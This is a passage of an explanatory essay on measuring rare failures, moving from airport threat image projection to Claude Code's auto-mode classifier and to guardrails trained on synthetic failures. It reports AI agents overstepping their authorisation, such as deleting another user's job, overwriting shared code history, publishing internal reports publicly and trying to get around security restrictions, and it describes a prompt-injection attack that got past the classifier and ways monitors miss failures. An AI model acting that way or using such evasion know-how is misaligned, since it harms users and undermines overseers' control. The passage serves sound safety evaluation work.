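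The objections to leaving patients without a score apply here too. Harassment raises another, because the person most harmed by a released post may be its target, who may not be in the holdout, so asking viewers for consent would not solve the problem. Abusers could also exploit random release by posting the same material repeatedly, as fraudsters can with payments. No platform could defend releasing images of child sexual abuse or credible threats of violence for measurement. Reviewers can still check whether removals of such material were correct and search for cases that got through, but the number of views prevented can only be estimated.

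## Airport baggage screening and threats inserted into live work

Airport staff can find out whether they were right to stop a bag by opening it, without letting a suspected bomb onto an aircraft. But hardly any bags contain a bomb or a gun, so screeners, the officers who read the X-ray images, get almost no practice at finding one, and their managers have too few cases to measure recall. Many airports therefore create synthetic failures with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-rays of real passengers' bags during ordinary work.

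The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who in 1964 discussed similar proposals for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes current practice. The software adds a prerecorded threat image to the scans of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the scan again with the fictional threat removed. If not, officers search the bag. A screener who misses an inserted threat also gets a message, as Hofer and Schwaninger explained in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005). The software records every response, and the share of inserted threats that a screener finds is their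 measured recall. Under European Union rules, screeners who score below a minimum must take extra training.

### How rarity makes screeners worse

Rarity also makes screeners less effective. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched artificial baggage images for target objects. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Across a wide range of search tasks, making targets rare has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

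Trained screeners also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. Wolfe's group gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of images, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners found a larger share of the objects in that set and remained better in the fifth, when threats were rare again. Practice may account for some of the later improvement.

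The main cause seems to be that people become less willing to raise an alarm. In signal detection theory, a searcher's ability to tell threats from harmless objects is

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a screener finds 90% of threats and wrongly stops 10% of harmless bags, which gives a d′ of about 2.56. If the screener becomes more cautious about raising alarms and stops only 2% of harmless bags, the same d′ implies a recall of about 69%. The miss rate has tripled, although the screener can tell a gun from a hairdryer as well as before.

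Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for raising an alarm rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while the change in d′ was indistinguishable from zero. Reported shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the average may be too high.

Most low-prevalence conditions in these experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of images, so an airport that inserts threats into 3% of bags is still in the range where psychologists find the effect. Inserting threats probably helps, because the shift grows as targets become rarer, but few experiments have tested rates below 1%.

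Feedback can make the problem worse. The threshold rose more in experiments that gave feedback after every image, probably because most of the messages confirmed that nothing was there. Projection sends no message when a screener correctly passes a harmless bag, but the screener can infer the same thing from the lack of a message. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who raises an alarm and learns that the software inserted nothing may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

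### Threats outside the library

Inserted threats may help screeners find only the kinds of weapon inserted, rather than making them search every bag more thoroughly. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target and gave feedback. When all 50 contained the same letter, students found more of that letter in the ordinary displays but no more of the other.

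Eye tracking suggested why. In a version where 80% of the extra displays contained one letter and 20% the other, students found 76% of targets instead of 68%. When there was no target, they still looked at only about 17 of the 24 items before giving up, but they looked first at items that resembled the more frequently inserted letter. By analogy, a library of threat images full of handguns might train screeners to look for handgun shapes.

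Letters are much simpler than luggage. The inserted threats may not need to match real ones exactly, since in an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group, inserting guns and knives helped people find different guns and knives. But in a training study described in Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*, 16 volunteers got better at spotting knives, and the improvement did not carry over to knives of other sizes. Inserting threats may therefore help screeners find a new model of gun, but it may not help them find a new kind of weapon.

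Even when threats are common overall, people may miss the rare kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a phone game in which players screened bags for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes a different approach, in which researchers taught novices to recognize permitted items so that they could rule those out and notice a threat they had never seen.

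Of seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. None of these experiments compared working checkpoints with and without projection, so its effect on detecting real weapons remains unknown.

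### How many inserted threats a score needs

Buser and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million inserted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how reliably the scores separate good screeners from poor ones. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, with the rest due to chance. If one set of images gives a reliability of r, then k times as many images give

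kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This standard formula closely matched the airport's data. For rough or between-group comparisons, psychologists usually want a reliability of at least 0.7. For decisions that affect an individual, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

| Reliability | Images needed, first half-year | Screeners who saw fewer | Images needed, last half-year | Screeners who saw fewer |
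|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

The airport aimed to insert threats into 2.9% of bags, so a screener had to check about 3,200 bags to see 93 inserted threats and about 25,000 to see 728. By the end of the study, no screener had seen enough of these threats in six months for a reliability of 0.9.

The requirement doubled because scores had risen. Once average recall passed 90%, most screeners scored near the maximum, and their scores differed too little to rank them. Reliability can be low even when each score is precise. If every screener had the same 95% chance of finding each threat, reliability would be zero, because any differences between their scores would be due to luck.

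When an airport uses a fixed pass mark, chance affects which screeners pass. Suppose the airport requires 85% recall and judges each screener on 100 images. About 4% of screeners whose true recall is 90% will fail by chance, and about 13% of those whose true recall is 80% will pass. These errors occur largely because the number of misses is small, about ten in 100 images for a screener with 90% recall.

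Groups of screeners are much easier to measure than individuals. CASRA (2024), a Swiss research center, describes a comparison of checkpoint and remote screeners based on 669,168 responses to inserted threats. With that much data, even a small difference between the groups should be visible.

### Comparison with real objects

In a covert test, someone tries to carry a real prohibited object past screeners who haven't been told about the test. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' projection scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests at the same airport, in which the object was always hidden in a bag. Screeners found 79% of the objects. For a screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average, the odds of finding the object were nearly 50% higher, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

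Projection scores therefore help show which screeners are good at finding weapons. An earlier study had found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another. The scores are less useful for estimating how many real weapons screeners would find, because screeners found a larger share of projected threats than of real objects.

Covert tests cannot easily replace projection. The screeners in this comparison averaged only 2.5 covert tests each over the four years, far too few to judge anyone individually. The results also depend on which tests an airport chooses, since the odds of finding the object were 88% lower in the most complex tests than in the simplest.

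The same caution applies to undercover tests in the United States, which covered the whole checkpoint and not only baggage screening. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams had gotten weapons or explosives past the TSA in 95% of attempts, according to Good Morning America. In 2017, an unnamed source put the failure rate at about 80%, but the report itself is classified, according to International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites 95% as a miss rate for baggage screeners, alongside laboratory results on rare targets. After another round of tests at eight airports in 2015, the inspector general blamed technology, procedures and human error, The Washington Times (2015) reported.

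A failed covert test is most useful when someone finds out why it failed. In 2008 the GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the TSA's inspectors did not systematically record the causes, which limited the agency's ability to fix the weaknesses. Officials replied that a failure can have several causes. Covert tests can still reveal weaknesses in, for example, how officers search bags by hand, whereas threat image projection tests only how a screener reads an image.

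### What makes an inserted threat a fair test

An inserted threat is a poor test if the screener can recognize it as fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 inserted threats from a European airport. The screeners judged that 24% had visible artifacts, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to the items around it, and that 26% showed unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged that 34% had at least one of these faults.

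The artifacts mattered less than the choice of bag. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta and colleagues tested 83 other screeners on the same images. The screeners found threats at an odd angle about 6.5 percentage points more often, but these made up only about a sixth of the images. Without them, the airport's overall miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%. Excluding the simplest bags lowered the share of threats found by about ten percentage points. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so the standard score overstates how often screeners would catch a real threat.

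An airport can correct for this if it knows which threats and bags it used. Let hₖ be recall for threats of kind k, and wₖ the share of real attacks that would be of that kind. Then

recall against real attacks = Σ wₖhₖ

Suppose screeners find 95% of threats in simple bags and 75% in cluttered ones, and the software inserts 60% of its threats into simple bags. The measured recall is 87%, but recall against attackers who always use cluttered bags is 75%. The airport has to guess how often attackers use each kind of bag, since it has so few real attacks to learn from. It also has no estimate of the detection rate, hₖ, for a weapon missing from the threat library, just as Stripe has no estimate of fraud at scores where it never releases a payment.

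Screeners can also become too familiar with the library. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two libraries, each with about 1,000 images showing some 250 objects from four angles. If the libraries held different objects, a screener who worked there for all four years would have seen each object about five times, and would usually have learned each time that it was a threat. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise in scores came from familiarity rather than greater skill.

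One recommendation is to replace the easiest images when average recall approaches 90%. This restores the differences between screeners' scores, but it makes scores from different years harder to compare, because a fall in recall may only mean that the images are harder. Keeping some images unchanged would make comparison easier until screeners became familiar with those too.

Recall alone can also reward the wrong behavior, because a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. The system that Buser and colleagues studied could not measure false alarms properly, because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as a large bottle of liquid. Some systems instead show a prerecorded image of a complete bag, with or without a threat. Staff can remove unrealistic images in advance and use the harmless bags to measure the false alarm rate. This works only where the screener can't see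 that the bag on the screen is different from the one in the machine.

A high insertion rate does not by itself invalidate the measured recall. If screeners can't tell inserted threats from real ones, their expectation of finding a threat affects both equally. The recall then describes screeners who work while threats are being inserted, and it may be too high for a checkpoint that stops inserting them.

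Newer scanners that produce three-dimensional images need new methods. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, by Wang, Megherbi and Breckon, describes the difficulty of extending projection to these scans. The findings about artifacts in flat images may not apply to three-dimensional ones.

### Training automated detectors

Engineers also train detection software on projected threats. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) describes how researchers scanned staged threats and projected them into images of harmless cargo because real examples were too rare to train on.

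Real images worked better than projected ones in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2019), which trained software to find firearms, firearm parts and knives in baggage. The best detector, trained only on real images, had a mean average precision of 0.88. This measure averages precision over levels of recall and types of object, and a perfect score is 1. Training on a mixture of the two kinds of image gave a lower score, and training on projected images alone gave the lowest.

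More recent results are better. *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* (2025) found that adding AI-generated threat images to real ones improved several detectors on several datasets. Detectors also learned more efficiently from these images than from those made by earlier methods, including projection. More realistic images may explain the better results, but the two studies also used different data and detectors.

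Software's alarm threshold stays where engineers set it, so a long run of harmless bags doesn't make it less likely to raise an alarm. But it could learn to recognize traces left by inserting the threat image, which a person would never notice. A detector that relied on those traces would do well on more projected images and could still miss a real gun. To rule this out, engineers need to test it on scans of real weapons packed in real bags. AI guardrails trained on invented failures carry the same risk of learning traces of how the examples were made.

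## Claude Code's auto mode and its 52 recorded failures

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software by taking actions such as editing files and running commands. Originally, users had to approve most actions. They approved 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as requests piled up. In March 2026 the company introduced auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that the classifier missed 17% of the real failures in its first evaluation, which included only 52.

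These failures were "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. In an example adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel a job. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else.

### How the classifier decides

Routine actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Riskier ones, including most commands and network requests, go to the classifier, which has two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the slower second stage examines the same information with step-by-step reasoning and clears most false alarms. In March both stages ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, according to *Permission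 modes* in Anthropic's current documentation.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and it keeps hostile instructions in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. But the classifier also lacks context. If the agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, but the classifier then did worse on overeager actions.

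When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. A false alarm usually requires only one retry. But because the agent does something else after a block, nobody sees what the blocked action would have done.

### The first evaluation

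Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The intervals in the table follow from the published rates.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 1,000 invented data thefts | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

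The slower check reduces wrongly blocked actions from 850 to 40, but also clears about five of the 52 real failures that the filter had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

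For a miss rate p measured on n failures, Wilson's formula gives the interval as

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses, and the formula gives 9.4% to 29.7%. For 57 misses among 1,000 thefts, it gives 4.4% to 7.3%. Narrowing the first interval to about three percentage points on either side would take roughly 600 real failures.

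The invented thefts can't substitute for more examples of overeager actions, because they test something else. The classifier can often recognize a theft, such as an attempt to send sensitive data to an outside server or hide a password in a web address, without working out what the user meant. To recognize an overeager action, it has to work that out. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference in miss rates is very unlikely to be chance. Pooling the sets would give a miss rate of 6.3%, determined almost entirely by the thefts. Adding more invented thefts would make that figure more precise but wouldn't improve the estimate for overeager actions.

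Having so few real failures also makes it hard to tell whether a new version is better. Suppose a new version catches four of the nine missed actions and everything the old one caught. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight. The new version would have to catch six of the nine, with no new misses, to bring that probability below 5%.

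### Where the 52 came from

Anthropic collected the 52 failures from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. The set is small because it includes an action only if Claude attempted something dangerous during real work and somebody noticed, saved and labeled it. Failures that nobody noticed are missing, so if people tend to overlook the same ambiguous cases as the classifier, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

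Anthropic also used the 52 failures to tune the fast filter and to choose what information the classifier should receive. Because the system was tested on cases that had influenced its design, the measured miss rate is probably somewhat too low.

Auto mode has since become the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic, so employees see far fewer requests they could refuse. Something similar happened at Nuro, a self-driving company, where an engineer had built a prototype that automatically approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. That would have produced a human decision on every sensitive action, but the engineer shelved the prototype when auto mode came out, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026).

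Blocked actions can partly replace the lost refusals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three from inside the company. One agent tried to publish a report on a public site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. Another tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. Anthropic could add such cases to its test set after inspecting them. But the classifier has already caught them, so they would not show what it misses, and including too many would exaggerate its recall.

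Public incident logs are another source of failure examples. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogs 199 incidents involving AI agents, 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, and rebuilds incidents as tests. Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents. The largest class is prompt injection on coding agents, in which text planted by an attacker hijacks the agent. An agent broke an explicit rule from its user in only eight incidents, and 14 of the 38 classes contain a single incident. A Claude agent reviewed 26 rebuilt versions and found faults in eight that made them invalid as tests.

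Researchers can also get more from each recorded failure by replaying the events that led up to it. For the system card (safety report) of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic took internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had acted destructively, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had models continue from there. *Claude Code*, a summary of the card, reports that on sessions recorded from the older Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.6 acted destructively again about 40% of the time and Mythos Preview about 15%. Mythos Preview also did better on sessions chosen from its own failures, which matters because choosing sessions in which Opus 4.6 had failed could bias the comparison against it. Replaying one incident gives many results, but they all concern the same situation.

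### The evidence for making auto mode the default

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans, and later for other customers. By then users were approving 97% of requests. The company published several comparisons to support the change.

In the largest experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, much as airports insert fictional threats into X-ray images. The command never ran. Anthropic compared each tester's decision with auto mode's on the same command.

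| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Blocking every command that either the tester or auto mode rejected would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

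The study is strong evidence that auto mode beats people who click through requests. It is weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the testers had no code of their own at risk. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", while the classifier's known weakness is judging consent. The 89% is compatible with the earlier estimate of 70% to 91% recall on real failures, but does not replace it.

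Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A language model rated how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested.

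Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have differed in their work or in how careful they were. The rates also use flagged sessions as the denominator, so flagging more sessions without serious harm lowers the rate. If 24 sessions in each mode contained serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The comparison would be more convincing if it used the total number of sessions in each mode.

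Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting invented attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Apollo had kept secret. The improved version caught about half of the secret attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these figures are not estimates of the miss rate in ordinary use.

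Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, this would put the success rate below about 0.4%. If repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same result, the evidence is closer to 72 independent trials, and the limit is about 4%. The experiment also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. At that rate, fewer than one in 720 attempts would succeed on average, even without auto mode.

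Customers' figures can also be hard to interpret. The software company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a block and took this as evidence that the classifier was useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. Someone would need to inspect a sample of the blocks to find out how many stopped a harmful action.

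### Simon Willison's criticism

When auto mode first appeared, the programmer Simon Willison objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that AI-based protections are unpredictable by nature. He preferred a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits on the files and network connections an agent can use. In August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wanted more independent confirmation of its resistance to prompt injection. Cat Wu, an Anthropic employee, had told him in a public conversation that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack."

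Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he said got past auto mode 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the attack and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to Willison directly, but it agrees with him that a classifier is not enough. It writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that any probabilistic defense will miss some failures, and that its engineers have put the most effort into sandboxes and other fixed limits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

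Outside tests also show how much the miss rate depends on the task. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found that it missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a very different workload.

### Labeling actions by inspection

An agent's blocked action remains in the session record, so a reviewer can often judge whether the user had authorized it. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is overeager (an invented figure) and that the classifier performs as it did in March. Among a million actions, the reviewer would find:

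| | Overeager | Harmless | Actions read per failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | 4,000 | 49 |
| Flagged by the filter, then cleared | 10 | 81,000 | 8,100 |
| Never flagged | 7 | 914,900 | 131,000 |

Reading all 4,083 blocked actions would turn up 83 that were blocked correctly, which gives the classifier a precision of about 2% and provides 83 training examples. Misses, the actions it should have blocked but allowed, are much harder to find. A reviewer who sampled allowed actions at random would read about 59,000 for each miss. Sampling only those that the fast filter flagged and the slower check cleared would cut this to about 8,100. But the filter doesn't flag every miss, so estimating recall would also require sampling the allowed actions it didn't flag.

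Users also supply some labels. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, and a user can approve one so the agent can retry it. Like appeals against removed posts, these approvals come only from people who object to a block. They are also doubtful evidence of safety, since users approve nearly everything.

A language model could read far more actions than people can, but its false alarms would add up. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested models on actions labeled against written rules, such as one about permanently deleting data. Eight models detected 85% to 90% of hazards, with false alarm rates of 1.2% to 2.7%. With 23 rules applied at once, they interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions.

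Sometimes the record doesn't contain enough information for any reviewer to judge a command. The same command may delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The reviewer then needs to see what the command does in that project.

### Which actions can run after a block

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests what a command does before deciding whether to block it. The system saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, runs the command there with the network switched off, and gives a language model a short report of the effects. If the model blocks the command, the system restores the snapshot. The operator therefore learns what a blocked command would have done inside the sandbox.

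The test used pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, but the command did damage in only one task of each pair. The system blocked the command in 84.3% of the harmful tasks and 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without a report of the command's effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. The sandbox added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. On a separate set of 682 tasks, replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with this system reduced harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0%.

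Replaying an action works only if its effects stay in the sandbox. An operator could instead let through a random sample of blocked actions, as Stripe does with blocked payments, but only if their effects can be reversed.

| Blocked action | Random release | Replay in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting local files | Possible with a complete backup | Shows which files would go |
| Deleting a production database | Unacceptable | Possible only on a copy |
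| Sending a password to an outside server | Unacceptable | Shows the attempt if the network is off |
| Emailing a colleague | Unacceptable without the user's consent | Shows the message but not its consequences |

An operator could release a small random share of blocked actions that are reversible and log the probability of release. This would show whether the agent finished the task and whether the user objected, which a sandbox cannot show. An agent often retries a blocked action in another form, so the operator should decide once per session whether to release, as Stripe does for a checkout. Random release is of limited use for agents because it gives no data on irreversible actions, which do the most damage and are never released. Replay can cover some of these, but only as well as the sandbox imitates the real system.

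### Shadow operation

An operator can also run a classifier in shadow or log-only mode, where it records what it would have done but blocks nothing. The operator can then compare the classifier's decisions with what happened, including for actions it would have blocked.

If the classifier is the only protection, shadow operation is a holdout that leaves every session unprotected. It is easier to justify where there is another safeguard. For example, before introducing auto mode, a company could run the classifier silently while employees continued to approve actions by hand. Many failures would probably still go ahead and become visible, because the paid testers refused so few dangerous commands. But the company would be recording warnings about harmful actions without passing them on. For irreversible actions, it would be safer to let the classifier block them, even though the company wouldn't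 learn what they would have done.

Once a classifier is in use, engineers can run a proposed replacement in shadow mode, which records its decisions without enforcing them. When the two classifiers disagree, engineers can see the outcome only if the current one allowed the action. If it blocked the action, the outcome is missing, as it is for a refused loan, and engineers have to inspect the action or replay it. Failures that both classifiers allow may go unnoticed unless someone reports them or reviewers find them in a random sample.

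A monitor can also review a whole session after it ends. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) considers one that reads the agent's actions and reasoning, then sends suspicious sessions to people for review. This monitor acts too late to prevent a failure, so the failure stays in the record. It can supply examples for a classifier that blocks actions, but only after the agent is in use. In the paper's scenario, the developer has to estimate the monitor's miss rate before the agent is in use, with no examples of the dangerous behavior the monitor might encounter.

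### Safer agents produce fewer examples

Training the agent better also leaves fewer failures to collect, even if the classifier stays the same. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports a test in which models could take destructive actions on a simulated production system. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 25.0% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 8.2% and Mythos Preview in 0.8%. If failures in real work fell in the same proportion, collecting another 52 from Mythos Preview would take about ten times as many sessions as from Opus 4.6.

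Anthropic has also found very few failures when monitoring later models. When it monitored Claude Opus 5 inside the company, it saw the model try to get around security restrictions or reach services without permission in fewer than 0.01% of responses. At that rate, finding 52 cases would take more than 520,000 responses, even if the monitor missed none. Anthropic reported the same upper limit for unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1.

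The old examples also become less representative as models improve. Anthropic's engineers observe that weaker models make more obvious errors, while stronger ones are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal. A classifier could therefore do well on the 52 recorded failures but miss a larger share of a newer model's failures. Each miss may also do more harm, because Anthropic now routinely gives its agents enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

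## AI guardrails trained on invented failures

A guardrail is a monitor that checks what an AI system reads, writes or plans to do. Anthropic's 52 recorded failures were enough for a rough test of auto mode, but far too few to train a guardrail. Many developers therefore have language models invent failures to train on. This is cheap and harms nobody, but a guardrail that catches invented failures may miss real ones.

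### How AuraGen makes a failure

*Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes AuraGen, a system that generates failures, and Safiron, a guardrail trained on them. Safiron checks an agent's whole plan before the agent acts on it. It classifies the plan as harmful or harmless, names the type of risk and gives a short explanation.

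AuraGen starts with a harmless plan. A language model receives a description of a workplace and the tools available there, then writes a user's request and the series of actions an agent might take. For example, a user might ask an office agent to email the monthly report to the sales team. The agent plans to find the file, look up the team's addresses and send the email.

AuraGen then picks one of eight types of risk, such as a privacy violation or financial loss, and one of four ways to insert it. The examples in the table are invented.

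| Method | Change to the plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | Replaces one action | Sends the report to an outside address |
| Several steps | Replaces a run of actions | Gathers salary files and attaches them to the email |
| New branch | Abandons the task partway through | Finds the file, then deletes the folder |
| Bridged branch | Adds a harmful detour but keeps the original last action | Posts the customer list online, then sends the report |

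Next, another model scores each altered plan from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including whether the later steps still make sense. A filter uses the scores to discard poor examples. The most useful filter was a simple classifier trained on human reviewers' decisions about which examples to keep. It raised Safiron's accuracy in naming the type of risk from 56% to 60%, but left recall at about 92%. A stricter rule requiring a score above 2 on every criterion slightly lowered both, perhaps because it discarded useful examples.

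The researchers generated about 20,000 examples. Even with GPT-5 as the generator, the whole set would have cost under $400, or less than two cents per example. They trained a small language model to imitate the correct answers, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The model received a full point for correctly labeling a plan harmless or naming the right risk, and half a point for flagging a harmful plan but naming the wrong risk.

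The mix of examples mattered more than the number. Changing from three harmless plans per harmful one to four harmful plans per harmless one raised recall by 15 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 examples often added only two to five points.

### How well Safiron did

Huang and colleagues tested Safiron on 1,001 harmless plans and 671 risky ones, a set they call Pre-Exec Bench. Eight language models wrote the plans, and the researchers kept only those that three human reviewers all approved. The last column of the table follows from the published accuracy and recall. (The paper calls recall "harmful detection precision".)

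| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 94.9% | 97.3% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2% | 60.2% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 79.3% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 82.2% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.8% | 97.8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 99.0% | 5% |

GPT-5 caught nearly every risky plan but also flagged about 95% of the harmless ones. Calling every plan harmless would have been 60% accurate, which is better than GPT-5 did. Safiron named the right type of risk for 65% of the risky plans it caught, compared with 42% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models.

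The test favored Safiron, however. The risky plans in the benchmark came from the same four insertion methods as Safiron's training data, and the model that generated the training data was one of the eight that generated the benchmark. The best filter was also trained on reviewers' decisions about benchmark plans. Safiron was trained on thousands of examples of what the researchers counted as harmful, while the general-purpose models relied on instructions.

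In a smaller test, two experts invented failures by editing harmless AuraGen plans into harmful ones for two multi-agent systems. Each system had 50 harmful and 50 harmless plans. Safiron, using an adapter that converts plans to a standard format, was over 90% accurate, somewhat lower than on the benchmark. With 100 plans, a score of 90% has a 95% interval of about 83% to 94%, so the drop could be slight or substantial.

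### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested a guardrail of this kind on live traffic. Its Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers it should refuse. The classifiers focus on jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, especially universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field.

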